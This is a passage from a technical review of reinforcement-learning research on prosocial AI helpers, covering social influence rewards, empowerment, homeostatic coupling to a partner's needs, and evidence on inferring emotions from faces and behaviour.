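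The rival method returns to inequity aversion, but multiplies each partner's reward by an estimate of how much that partner changed the scene. The agent makes this estimate by predicting what it would be seeing now if the partner had not been there. This method scored highest in both games, at 663 and 686. Because it uses the others' rewards as well as their actions, these scores don't show that actions alone are enough.

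### Influence without benevolence

The influence formula does not depend on whether the partner gains. Suppose the helper in the worked example instead chooses whether to aim its fining beam at the partner. If the partner runs away with probability 0.9 when the beam points at it and 0.3 otherwise, the helper earns 0.23 for the threat, the same as it earned for showing the way to the apples.

Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may influence another in a "non-cooperative way", and that cooperation may depend on the game and on the balance between the two rewards. They also mention a video-game opponent by Guckelsberger and colleagues whose objective included a closely related quantity, its control over the player's next state. That design was deliberately hostile, since the opponent also tried to reduce the player's own control. (Agents that pursued control over the player mostly just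 stayed near the player.)

In a related experiment, another social signal also apparently helped whichever side had it. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for predicting what others believed. Two "good" agents tried to stay near a target without revealing its location to an adversary. Without the extra reward, the good agents scored 2.2 and the adversary scored −15.2. When the good agents had the reward, they scored 2.8 and the adversary scored −17.8. When the adversary had it instead, the good agents scored 1.6 and the adversary scored −14.0. The results are preliminary and come from one simple game.

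Jaques and colleagues reply that influence through messages does not have this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and the part of its network that chooses actions learns only from extrinsic reward, so it should change its plans only if the message helps it earn more. Their data fit this account. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn the most, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was also rare, rising above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, as one would expect if listeners respond selectively.

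The correlation doesn't show which causes which, since a more capable agent might both earn more and make better use of messages. The argument also relies on repeated contact, where a speaker that lies is soon ignored. Jaques and colleagues accept that this may not hold when agents meet only once. More importantly, the reply doesn't apply to physical actions, because an agent can't ignore a blocked path or a fine of 50. So the safeguard covers messages, but the version that learned from observed actions alone still rewards any effect on the partner, good or bad.

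### Giving the partner more choice

A helper can get a benevolent direction back, still without knowing what its partner wants, if its reward depends on how much the partner is able to do. Most goals are easier to reach from a position with many ways forward. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, reward a helper for its partner's "choice", which they measure in three ways:

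- discrete choice is the number of different states the partner can reach in n steps;
- entropic choice is the entropy, or spread, of the states it is likely to be in after n steps;
- immediate choice is the entropy of its next action.

All three depend on the partner's current policy. In principle, a helper can estimate them by watching where the partner goes, without access to the partner's reward.

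In the first set of grid worlds, the partner had already learned to go for an apple. In one world, a door in the partner's way stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future went to the switch and stayed there, while short-sighted helpers did nothing useful.

A second test used a foraging game in which two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper's reward depended only on the partner's immediate choice, not on apples, yet it helped the partner collect about as many apples as a helper trained on the partner's own reward did. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the partner's immediate choice shielded it from its pursuers, and it was caught less often than with helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to more frequent feedback. The partner's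 reward changes only when a pursuer catches it, whereas its choice shrinks as the pursuers close in, so helpers trained on choice get feedback at every step.

They did not test learning from observation in these two games. They computed the helpers' reward from the partner's own policy to avoid estimation errors, so the helpers again had privileged access. The results show that choice is a useful signal when a helper has access to it.

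Immediate choice is measured by entropy, so a helper that maximises it prefers a partner that can't decide. When a partner has two open paths and takes each half the time, the entropy is 0.69. If one path is clearly better and the partner takes it 95% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.20, although both paths are still open.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids this by measuring what the partner could do, regardless of what it usually does. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's sequence of actions and the state it ends up in. When actions have deterministic effects, this equals the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A person who can't move has an empowerment of ln 1 = 0. A second reachable place adds 0.69, while an eleventh adds less than 0.1, so a helper gains most by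 freeing someone who is stuck. Opening another door to a room the person can already enter adds nothing.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add this quantity to a helper's reward:

R = R_original + c_emp · E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c_emp is its weight. The helper has to know where the person is, what moves they can make and what would follow from each, so it needs a working model of the world. Franzmeyer and colleagues object to this requirement and propose choice, a measure that a helper can estimate without such a model.

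In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side that only the helper could move. They compared the empowerment helper with one that guessed the person's goal from their movements, over 100 random goals. When the guessing helper had two candidate goals, one of them correct, it succeeded every time and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded half the time when every cell was a candidate, and 55% of the time when it had a short list that left out the true goal. It failed by pushing a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, so it never moved the block away. The empowerment helper succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average.

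The second experiment tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a hard video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. Computing true empowerment was too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each position and used the spread of the lander's final positions as a substitute. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that had the empowerment term. Players' comments suggest that the better copilot steadied and slowed the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters, and that most of them could manage with less control. Both copilots also learned from a reward for landing in the right place, although neither could see where that was. The experiment therefore shows that empowerment improves a helper trained partly on the person's goal, but not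 how well it would work without that training.

### When more options do not help

Reaching a goal often means giving up options. When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering, because a lander has no options left once it is on the ground. Franzmeyer and colleagues saw the same problem in a grid world where the partner could reach an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor without help. Few cells are within reach from inside the corridor, so some helpers with a short horizon stood in the entrance and kept the partner out. With a longer horizon, they stayed out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method at three horizons, but no single setting led the helper to both open the door in the first world and leave the corridor free in the second.

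*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a later study of empowerment as a basis for assistance, identifies this conflict as perhaps the main risk of the approach. Looking further ahead solved the corridor case because the partner soon came out again, but it would not help when a person wants something that permanently reduces their options. For example, someone who sells a house to pay for an operation has fewer options afterwards but may have chosen well.

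The study also assumes that there is only one person to assist. With others present, a helper can widen one person's options by narrowing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids with movable boxes. A helper served one partner while a bystander pursued its own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with a helper that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts per row.

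| What the helper could do | Maximising the partner's empowerment | Inferring the partner's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These percentages count any loss, however small. Because losses are measured against a random helper, they also include some layouts where the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the trained helper left it there. A random helper would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so leaving it in place counts as disempowerment.

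The two objectives did about equally badly when the helper could move only nearby boxes, but their results diverged as it became more capable. A goal-inferring helper that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander moved near the partner. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the partner's goal. The empowerment helper had less reason to freeze anyone, since its calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random. But it did harm in other ways. When it could only push boxes, it ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

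An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the partner's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment helper had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the partner earned significantly less reward. They weighted both people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to put first. The helper also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder as more people share the space.

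## Coupling to other agents' internal states

An apple helps a starving partner more than a full one, but in Cleanup and Harvest it gives either one a reward of 1. Measures of choice and empowerment also don't capture this difference, because they count a partner's options without regard to what it lacks. A helper coupled to its partner's internal state has a signal that reflects how much its help benefits the partner, which is a lot when the partner's energy is low and little or nothing when it has just eaten.

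### How much a meal is worth

If we again ignore the energy that agents burn at each step, feeding a partner at energy s in the grid world of Yoshida and Man produces a homeostatic reward of

100 × [s² − (s + 0.1)²] = −20s − 1.

Suppose a helper has one meal and three partners within reach.

| Partner's energy | Reward for an apple | Homeostatic reward for a meal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
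| 0 (the set point) | 1 | −1 |

A helper coupled to apple rewards has no reason to prefer any of the three partners, but one coupled to need feeds the hungriest and can tell when to stop. Five meals in a row take that partner from −0.5 to its set point and are worth 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, while a sixth would be worth −1.

Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of the apples each agent has eaten, which fade over time. These totals track need more closely, since an agent with a low total has not eaten lately. But they would not reflect an injury, or show that a partner burns energy twice as fast as the others.

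The size of the signal depends on how drive grows with distance from the set point. If drive equaled that distance, a meal would give a reward of 10 for any partner at least one meal short, however hungry it was. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward grows with hunger only if drive rises more steeply farther from the set point, which in their formula requires n > m. They choose this shape partly because hungrier rats work harder for the same food. An engineer building a robot has no such data and must decide how much worse a battery at 10% is than one at 20%.

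The −1 for feeding a full partner also reflects Yoshida and Man's choice to penalise distance from the set point in both directions. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes this two-sided objective from a one-sided one, where an agent minimises only its shortfall and would do nothing to become hungry again once it was full. With the two-sided version, the helper gains when an overfed partner burns off energy, and it would gain from taking food away from such a partner if the game allowed it. With the one-sided version, overfeeding does no harm, so a helper with food to spare has no reason to stop. The two-sided version suits a body that suffers from overeating, and the one-sided version suits a battery that stops charging when full.

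A partner's need can also differ from its reward. Keramati and Gutkin model food rich in fat, sugar or salt by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for eating it, and their simulated agent then eats past its set point and stays past it. In the grid world, a bonus of 5 per meal would make the partner's own reward 4 at the set point, and eating would remain rewarding until its energy reached 0.2. A helper coupled to the partner's reward would feed it up to that level, whereas a helper coupled to its drive would stop at the set point. It isn't obvious which helper is better, because the second protects the partner's health by refusing it something it wants, and the partner might reasonably object.

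### Food sharing when the helper knows the need

Yoshida and Man began with a small world inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. The helper has food and the partner has none. Each is either fed or hungry. A fed agent becomes hungry with probability 0.1 at each step unless it eats, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it eats. At each step the helper either eats or passes the food, and the partner cannot act. The episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

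Each agent has only two energy states, fed and hungry, and its drive is the negative logarithm of how desirable its current state is. Drive is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when the agent is fed and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 when it is hungry, so becoming hungry raises drive by about 2.94. A coupled helper adds half of its partner's drive to its own.

Suppose the helper is fed and the partner is hungry. Passing the food feeds the partner, which is worth half of 2.94, or 1.47. It also gives the helper a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, an expected loss of 0.29. The net gain is about 1.18, before any scaling by β. Eating gains nothing, because the helper stays fed and the partner stays hungry. The table gives the same one-step calculation for all four situations.

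| Helper | Partner | Value of eating | Value of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | 0 | 1.18 |
| Fed | Fed | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| Hungry | Hungry | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Hungry | Fed | 2.80 | 0 |

A helper that looked only one step ahead would therefore pass in one situation out of four, when it was fed and its partner was not. Without coupling it would never pass, because passing can only put its own energy at risk. Yoshida and Man (2024) reach the same conclusion in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, using the full diagram of state changes to show that eating is always best for the helper's own homeostasis.

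They trained helpers under four conditions, with 20 runs of each.

| Condition | Partner's energy is an input to the policy | Partner's drive enters the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes, with weight 0.5 |
| Full | Yes | Yes, with weight 0.5 |

Episodes could last up to 2,000 steps. Under the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, helpers did not learn to share and episodes stayed short. Under the "affective" and "full" conditions, both agents stayed alive for long periods.

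The affective helper could not see whether its partner was hungry, so it passed food very often. This makes sense because, over a single step, a fed helper does better by passing food than by eating it once the chance that its partner is hungry exceeds one in nine. A partner that has just eaten has a 10% chance of being hungry after one step without food and a 19% chance after two, so a fed helper that cannot see its partner should pass about every other step, even though much of that food goes to a partner that doesn't need it.

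The full helper passed more often when the partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man measured this by counting passes, but the count also depends on how often the partner got hungry. They acknowledge that the affective helper's low count probably reflects how rarely its partner got hungry. A better measure would be the share of the partner's hungry moments in which the helper passed.

### Carrying food and rescuing a partner

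In the second world, five cells lie in a row, with food at the right end and the partner stuck at the left end. The helper has to pick up the food, carry it across and hand it over. Each agent's energy falls by 0.003 per step, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

The helper has enough time to feed both agents. Each agent needs one meal about every 33 steps to replace what it burns. A delivery takes ten steps, including the walk back, and the helper's own meal takes two, so feeding both agents takes 12 of those 33 steps. Even so, helpers in the none and cognitive conditions did not learn to make deliveries, while those in the affective and full conditions did.

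The grid also gives better evidence about selective helping. Yoshida and Man recorded the partner's energy each time it ate in a test run. The affective helper fed the partner at widely varying energy levels, and the partner's drive varied a lot as a result. Yoshida and Man suggest that the helper fed indiscriminately because it could not see the partner's energy, which fits the food-sharing result. Coupling gave the helper a reason to help, but it needed to observe the partner to time that help well.

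The third world is an open field in which both agents can move, eat and share. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can't move, so it can no longer feed itself. Yoshida and Man call a body vulnerable when failing to look after it makes it harder to look after. While both agents can move, each has a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that drops its energy straight to −0.7. An injured agent loses 0.001 per step, so it has about 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the episode ends.

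Again, agents without coupling did not rescue each other, and episodes stayed short. Agents with coupling survived longer, and Yoshida and Man show one sequence in which an agent fetches food for its immobile partner, which then moves again. The survival times are stronger evidence than this sequence, which is a single chosen example.

Anyone who wants to repeat this experiment will need to settle how much energy an agent gains from a meal in the field, which is 0.1 in the 2025 paper but 0.3 in Yoshida and Man's 2024 version. A meal worth 0.3 would take an injured agent well clear of the point at which it stops moving, whereas an agent given 0.1 would soon need another meal.

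### Adding drives is adding rewards

The coupled helper's reward is β times the fall in D_helper + w · D_partner. Since this is a sum, it separates into two parts:

r = β(D_helper,t − D_helper,t+1) + w · β(D_partner,t − D_partner,t+1) = r_helper + w · r_partner

Here r_partner is the reward the partner would receive as a homeostatic learner with the same β. Apart from overall scale, the sum is the weighted average that Peysakhovich and Lerer used, and a w of 0.5 gives the partner's reward one third of the total weight.

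If Yoshida and Man had given the helper its partner's homeostatic reward instead of the partner's drive, every number in training would have been the same. Their experiments show that a helper needs some coupling in these worlds, but they can't show that coupling to internal states works better than coupling to rewards. The designs differ in whether the reward measures relief of need or counts apples, and in how the helper gets the signal. A helper that meets a starving partner for the first time can act on the partner's current energy if it can see it. To work out that energy from rewards, the helper would have to know the partner's starting level and add up all the rewards the partner had received since.

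The equivalence depends on adding the drives. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula combines needs in a way that lets one weaken the pull of another. If the partner's energy were another variable in that formula, with n = 4 and m = 2, raising it from −0.5 to −0.4 would be worth 9 to a helper at its own set point, but only 5.7 to a helper at −0.5. Under Yoshida and Man's sum, the same change is worth 4.5 to either helper, because the partner's half-weighted drive falls by the same amount. Under this sum, a hungry helper may still eat first, but only because its own meal is worth more.

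Keramati and Gutkin left open how their theory could cover social rewards, since these are not tied to a regulated variable in the agent's own body. Coupling avoids this problem by using the partner's regulated variable.

### What the helper minimises over time

The discounted sum of these rewards shows what a coupled helper is working towards. Writing D for the combined drive, the sum is

βΣγᵗ(D_t − D_{t+1}), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

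Every later drive appears in it twice. D₁, for example, appears once with weight −1, at the end of the first step, and once with weight γ, at the start of the second. The two add up to −(1 − γ). Doing the same for every step gives

Σγᵗr_{t+1} = β[D₀ − (1 − γ)ΣγᵗD_{t+1}].

The helper can't change D₀, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping the later drives low. Yoshida and Man set γ to 0.99 and, in the grid and the field, β to 100. Since β(1 − γ) is then 1, the helper is in effect penalized at every step by its own drive plus half its partner's, with later steps counting for less. Leaving a partner at −0.5 adds 0.125 to the penalty at each step.

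Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only finite paths that end at the set point, where drive is zero. The agents in the grid burn energy at every step and never settle there. The infinite sum covers them too, if drive stays bounded. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* derives the same reward as part of a method for a wider class of problems.

Yoshida and colleagues point out a link to reward shaping, in which a designer adds a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. We can see the link by splitting the reward into β(D_t − γD_{t+1}) and −β(1 − γ)D_{t+1}. The first part has the form of such a bonus, and the second is an ongoing penalty that determines the best policy. So the 4.5 that a helper receives for feeding a partner at −0.5 is mostly early credit for penalties it will avoid later. This is useful to a learner because the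 credit comes at the moment of helping.

A helper that minimises later drives may also have a reason to act before any need exists. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that received a cue before each dose of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The agent learned to start warming itself at the cue. Similarly, a coupled helper could learn to feed a full partner before a predictable shortage, accepting a small loss now to avoid a larger one later. Yoshida and Man's worlds give no warning of shortages, so they do not test this.

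### Does ending the episode add a hidden incentive?

In all three of Yoshida and Man's worlds, the partner's death also ends the episode for the helper. This might give even a selfish helper a reason to keep its partner alive, in which case the coupling would explain less of the helping.

The sum above suggests, however, that ending an episode does not punish a selfish helper that has just eaten. If an episode stops at step T and the learner counts no reward after that, the sum is the same as if both agents had stayed at their final energy levels forever. In the food-sharing world, a fed helper that eats at every step earns exactly 0 from then on, the same as if the episode had ended.

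In the field, a selfish agent may even do better by letting its partner die. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent with an injured partner is safe from them until it revives the partner.

A coupled helper loses when its partner dies, because the partner's drive stays permanently at its final value. The ending rule limits this loss, since without it the partner's energy could keep falling and its drive could keep rising. The results fit this account, because helpers in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions faced the same rule and did not learn to help.

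The worry would be justified if the agent instead received a reward of 1 per apple. It would then lose all its future apples when the episode ended, so it might keep a partner alive purely to protect its own future reward.

This argument also limits what we can conclude from the cognitive condition. A selfish helper gains nothing by helping in any of the three worlds, so seeing its partner's need could not give it a reason to help, and observation alone was almost certain to fail. A stronger test would use a world where helping sometimes benefits the helper, for instance because a rescued partner can later return the favour, and check whether agents that see each other's needs use that information.

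### A hand-built helper

Sanyal removed the ending rule, so that the helper's episode continues after the partner dies, and replaced learning with a planner whose every step he could inspect. Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, had built the controller for a single agent, to study proposed markers of consciousness. It imagines the results of possible actions and scores them on four predicted quantities:

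- valence, or how close the agent is to its set point, with weight 2.0;
- arousal, which reflects prediction errors and demands on the body, with weight −1.2;
- salience, a sensory signal that a feedback loop can prolong, with weight −0.8;
- body-budget error, with weight −0.4.

In the first task, the helper has energy 0.55 and one item of food, and its partner has energy 0.20. The helper chooses once, either to eat the food or to pass it to the partner. It eats the food when λ, the weight of the partner's distress in the helper's own, is below about 0.91, and passes it when λ is higher. Without coupling, the helper ends with energy 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. With λ = 0.95, they end with 0.54 and 0.44.

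Sanyal breaks down the score for passing minus the score for eating. Salience makes no difference to it, so the table leaves it out.

| Coupling | Valence | Arousal | Body-budget error | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.500 | 0.150 | −0.050 | −0.400 | Eat |
| λ = 0.95 | −0.100 | 0.208 | −0.031 | 0.077 | Pass |

Most of the change comes from valence, which counts much less heavily against passing once the helper shares its partner's distress. But valence still favours eating at λ = 0.95, and so does body-budget error. Only arousal favours passing, and it did so before there was any coupling. Coupling makes passing almost as good as eating, but without the arousal term this helper would still eat. The threshold of 0.91 is therefore specific to one controller in one situation, and doesn't show much about how much weight a helper needs to give its partner in general.

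### Rescue in a corridor

The second task requires planning. The helper starts in the middle of a corridor, with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in between. The helper plans ten steps ahead in an 18-step episode.

Without coupling, the helper fetches the food, eats it and stays idle while the partner's energy falls to 0.02, whether or not the helper has access to the partner's state. With coupling, the helper carries the food across and passes it to the partner at step 9. The partner ends at 0.27, and the helper ends at 0.605 instead of 0.745. Sanyal counts this as a rescue because the partner's energy rises above its starting level, and does not require it to return to the set point.

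Sanyal then used lesions, which disable one part of a system to see what depends on it. Helping continued after a sham lesion, which left the coupling working, but stopped when he switched the coupling off or gave the helper a wrong value for its partner's energy. The helper therefore relied on correct information about its partner. Sanyal repeated each condition with 64 random seeds, but nothing in these tasks is random, so all 64 runs of a condition were identical and the repeats add no further evidence for the effect.

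### Is it a relabelled social reward?

Sanyal says that his coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus". He points out that there is no separate welfare term and that the lesions abolish helping while leaving the rest of the planner unchanged.

The lesions can't settle whether the planner has a separate welfare term, because Sanyal's results would be expected with or without one. If the planner had such a term, setting its weight to zero would also stop the helping and leave everything else unchanged, and feeding the term the wrong energy value could do the same.

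The history of the score also counts against the claim. In the single-agent controller, body-budget error was the agent's own distance from its set point. The same term now holds the coupled distress, so it measures something about the partner even though the planner gained no new term.

Some evidence favours Sanyal. He kept the four weights from the single-agent controller, so he did not choose them to produce helping. The redefined term accounts for only 0.019 of the 0.477 change in the score. The coupled distress also feeds into the helper's running estimate of its own energy, which a separate welfare term would not affect. According to his equations, a needier partner pushes that estimate up, so the helper may overestimate its energy. This is a difference in mechanism, but a designer might not want it.

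The claim is therefore right about how the agents are coupled but weaker about what motivates the helper. A more informative experiment would vary the helper's own energy and test whether its willingness to help changes in a way that a fixed welfare term could not reproduce.

Sanyal is more cautious about observation. When λ is 0, the partner's state doesn't enter the score, so observing it can't change the helper's behaviour. He says this shows only that observation has no effect in this controller, and that it might support helping in richer systems. The helper also behaves identically in his affective and full conditions, because the coupling already includes everything the extra observation would add. The two conditions differed in Yoshida and Man's experiments, because their affective helper had to choose its actions without seeing its partner's energy.

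### When coupling does not lead to help

Sanyal also tested five values of λ from 0 to 1 in the corridor at three levels of metabolic load, which sets how much energy agents burn and how much they get from food. Under low load, the helper rescued its partner at every tested λ from 0.25 upwards, although helping left it much worse off at λ = 1 than at lower values. Under medium and high load, it did not help at any λ.

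So this helper fails when a partner is likely to need it most. The sweep does not show why, because load changes the energy needed to live, the energy needed to move and the value of food together. A higher λ might make up for trips that use more energy, but it can't help if the food would arrive too late or if the benefit lies beyond the ten steps the planner considers. Even under low load, the helper passes the food at step 9, close to the limit of its first plan. With a slightly longer corridor, it might never set out, however strongly it was coupled to its partner.

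## Whether internal states can be inferred from outside

The coupled helpers that Yoshida and Man trained could observe their partner's energy directly, which a nurse or a household robot could not do. Coupling to need is therefore realistic only if a helper can infer what others need from what they show or do, and researchers disagree about how well this can be done. Yoshida and Man argue that a helper can learn to read a partner whose body works like its own. Psychologists who have reviewed the evidence on human faces doubt that faces reliably show emotion, and theorists have proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants.

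### Reading a partner by way of oneself

In further experiments, Yoshida and Man hid the partner's energy and let the helper see only its outward expression. Their method has four steps.

1. Both agents have the same encoder, the fixed network that turns energy into a five-number expression.
2. The helper knows its own energy and its own expression, so it can train a second network, the self-decoder, to get from the expression back to the energy. Training reduces the average squared difference between the decoder's output and the helper's true energy.
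3. The helper puts the partner's expression through the same decoder and takes the output as an estimate of the partner's energy.
4. It works out the partner's drive from this estimate and adds it to its own at the usual weight of 0.5.

The helper never receives the partner's true energy, even during training, so nobody has to supply labelled examples of hungry partners.

In the two versions of observing, the helper's policy received either the partner's five raw numbers or the energy the decoder had estimated from them. Yoshida and Man also repeated each condition with an untrained decoder with random weights. The table shows the mean number of steps both agents survived in the grid world after learning, over 20 runs, with its 95% confidence interval.

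| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observing only, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observing only, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled and observing, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled and observing, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so the helpers that only observed did roughly as well as no helper. Coupled helpers with a trained decoder kept both agents alive six to eight times as long.

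Observing the decoded energy instead of the raw expression made no significant difference to a coupled helper. A policy can learn by trial and error how to respond to a given expression, because the reward indicates which actions worked. But nothing similar corrects the reward itself, so if the decoder behind it decodes the partner's energy incorrectly, the helper learns to improve the decoded value rather than the partner's actual state.

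### The untrained decoder

Yoshida and Man did not expect the results in the right-hand column. A decoder with random weights has learned nothing about energy, yet coupled helpers that used one kept their partners alive three to five times as long as helpers without coupling. Training the decoder clearly improved results for helpers that also observed. For those that were only coupled, the intervals for trained and random decoders overlap, so the benefit of training is less certain.

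Run lengths varied widely around the averages. An interval of ±791 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, which is more than the mean, so a few runs must have lasted very long while many ended early.

Yoshida and Man do not explain the result, but they suspect that the grid's continuous energy scale is responsible. They note that the result did not occur in the food-sharing world, where energy has only two levels. The networks' arithmetic may explain why the scale matters. Both networks only multiply, add and set negative values to zero. If the constants they add are small, an agent twice as far from zero energy has an expression twice as large, and even a random decoder then gives an output twice as large. The estimated drive is the square of that output. It has the wrong size, but it is still lowest when the partner's energy is zero, which happens to be the set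 point.

On this account, an untrained decoder gives the helper an incentive to bring its partner towards the set point, but the strength of that incentive depends on chance, which would explain the spread between runs. With only two energy levels, a random decoder could just as easily assign the lower drive to the hungry level. Moving the set point to 0.3 would test this account, because a trained decoder should still work and an untrained one should fail.

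### What the self-decoder assumes

The most important assumption is that both agents have the same encoder, which Yoshida and Man justify by the similarity of animals within a species. If the partner's body instead showed everything half as strongly, the helper would read an energy of −0.6 as −0.3. A meal would be worth 11 to this partner, or 5.5 to the helper after weighting, but the helper would estimate the weighted value at about 1.4. If the helper's own energy were −0.2, eating the meal would be worth 3 to it, so it would eat when it should have shared.

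The expression also depends on energy alone and contains no noise. In a body with several needs, hunger and injury might look much the same, and five visible numbers may not be enough to separate them. The encoder is fixed, so the partner can't choose what it shows, for example by exaggerating its hunger.

Besides having a body similar to its partner's, the helper has to perceive its own expression from the outside, which people rarely do. It also learns only from energy levels it has experienced. A helper that has always eaten well has few examples of what severe hunger looks like, so it has to extrapolate when its partner most needs help.

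None of this carries over when a machine infers what a human is feeling. A household robot could record its battery level and indicator lights for years without learning what a hungry person looks like. Its designer has to use data about people instead of the robot's data about itself, and someone has to decide what each person in the data was feeling.

### What human faces reveal

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the "common view" that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. An observer can infer an emotion from an expression only if people usually make that expression when they have the emotion (reliability) and rarely make it otherwise (specificity).

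Facial expressions had low reliability as signs of emotion. The largest analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional events, and the correlation between the face and a measure of the emotion was 0.32. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* summarises a later update with 76 studies, which gave nearly the same values, 22% and 0.31.

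Specificity is mostly unknown because few studies report how often people make the face without the emotion, and that rate strongly affects whether the emotion can be inferred from the face. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 19% of those moments, and scowls in 5% of other moments because of concentration or bright light. Then only one scowl in six would come from anger.

One field study in the review looked at judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 gave the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. People come much closer to the expected faces when researchers ask them to pose an emotion, probably because they make the face they believe they make when they feel it. A system trained on posed pictures therefore learns stereotyped expressions.

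Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a facial movement varies with the person, the culture and the situation, and that companies claiming to detect emotions actually detect movements. They do not claim that faces carry no information.

A helper may only need to know that someone is in distress, though, not whether they are angry or afraid. The evidence that distress can be inferred from outside is mixed. In an early experiment, babies scowled when a researcher took a cookie away, and the investigators described this as anger. Years later, members of the same team concluded that such movements accompany unpleasantness and distress in general, which a helper could still use. But researchers have also described knitted brows in 20-week-old fetuses as distress, although the scans were brief and non-invasive and the mothers were at rest.

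Pain is one of the internal states that can be inferred better from outside. In *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions*, observers rated other people's pain over a video call or from a recording, and their ratings correlated with the sufferers' own at 0.65 and 0.64. The average error was within two points on a 100-point scale, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. The standard deviation of the errors was about 16 points, so an observer could still misjudge a particular person's pain.

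### Machines that read emotion

An emotion-reading system's measured accuracy depends on the ground truth, the answers researchers count as correct. Many tests use the emotion an actor was trying to show. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* reports an average accuracy of about 74% on two datasets recorded under controlled conditions. On two harder collections of acted clips, the averages were 44% and 36%.

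All the general vision-language models in that comparison, which take in images and produce text, also favoured "happy" and often failed to identify fear, disgust or anger at all. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* also found a bias towards positive emotions in three generative models, which were tested on acted expressions with a fixed list of answers. This bias is especially harmful in a coupled helper, which has no reason to help someone whose distress it reads as contentment.

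Other tests use observers' judgements. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a vision-language model described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 with those of human annotators. In a second study, their similarity to the participants' own reports of their feelings was lower, at 0.693. These scores measure closeness of meaning, not the percentage of correct answers. Participants gave their reports after the robot had finished handing over objects, so faulty memory may explain part of the gap.

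*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how well models trained on observers' labels predict speakers' own reports of how they felt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant people felt and about 0 for how activated or calm they felt. When people spoke about something that mattered to them personally, agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The signal may therefore be better in the situations where help matters most, although the models still could not predict activation.

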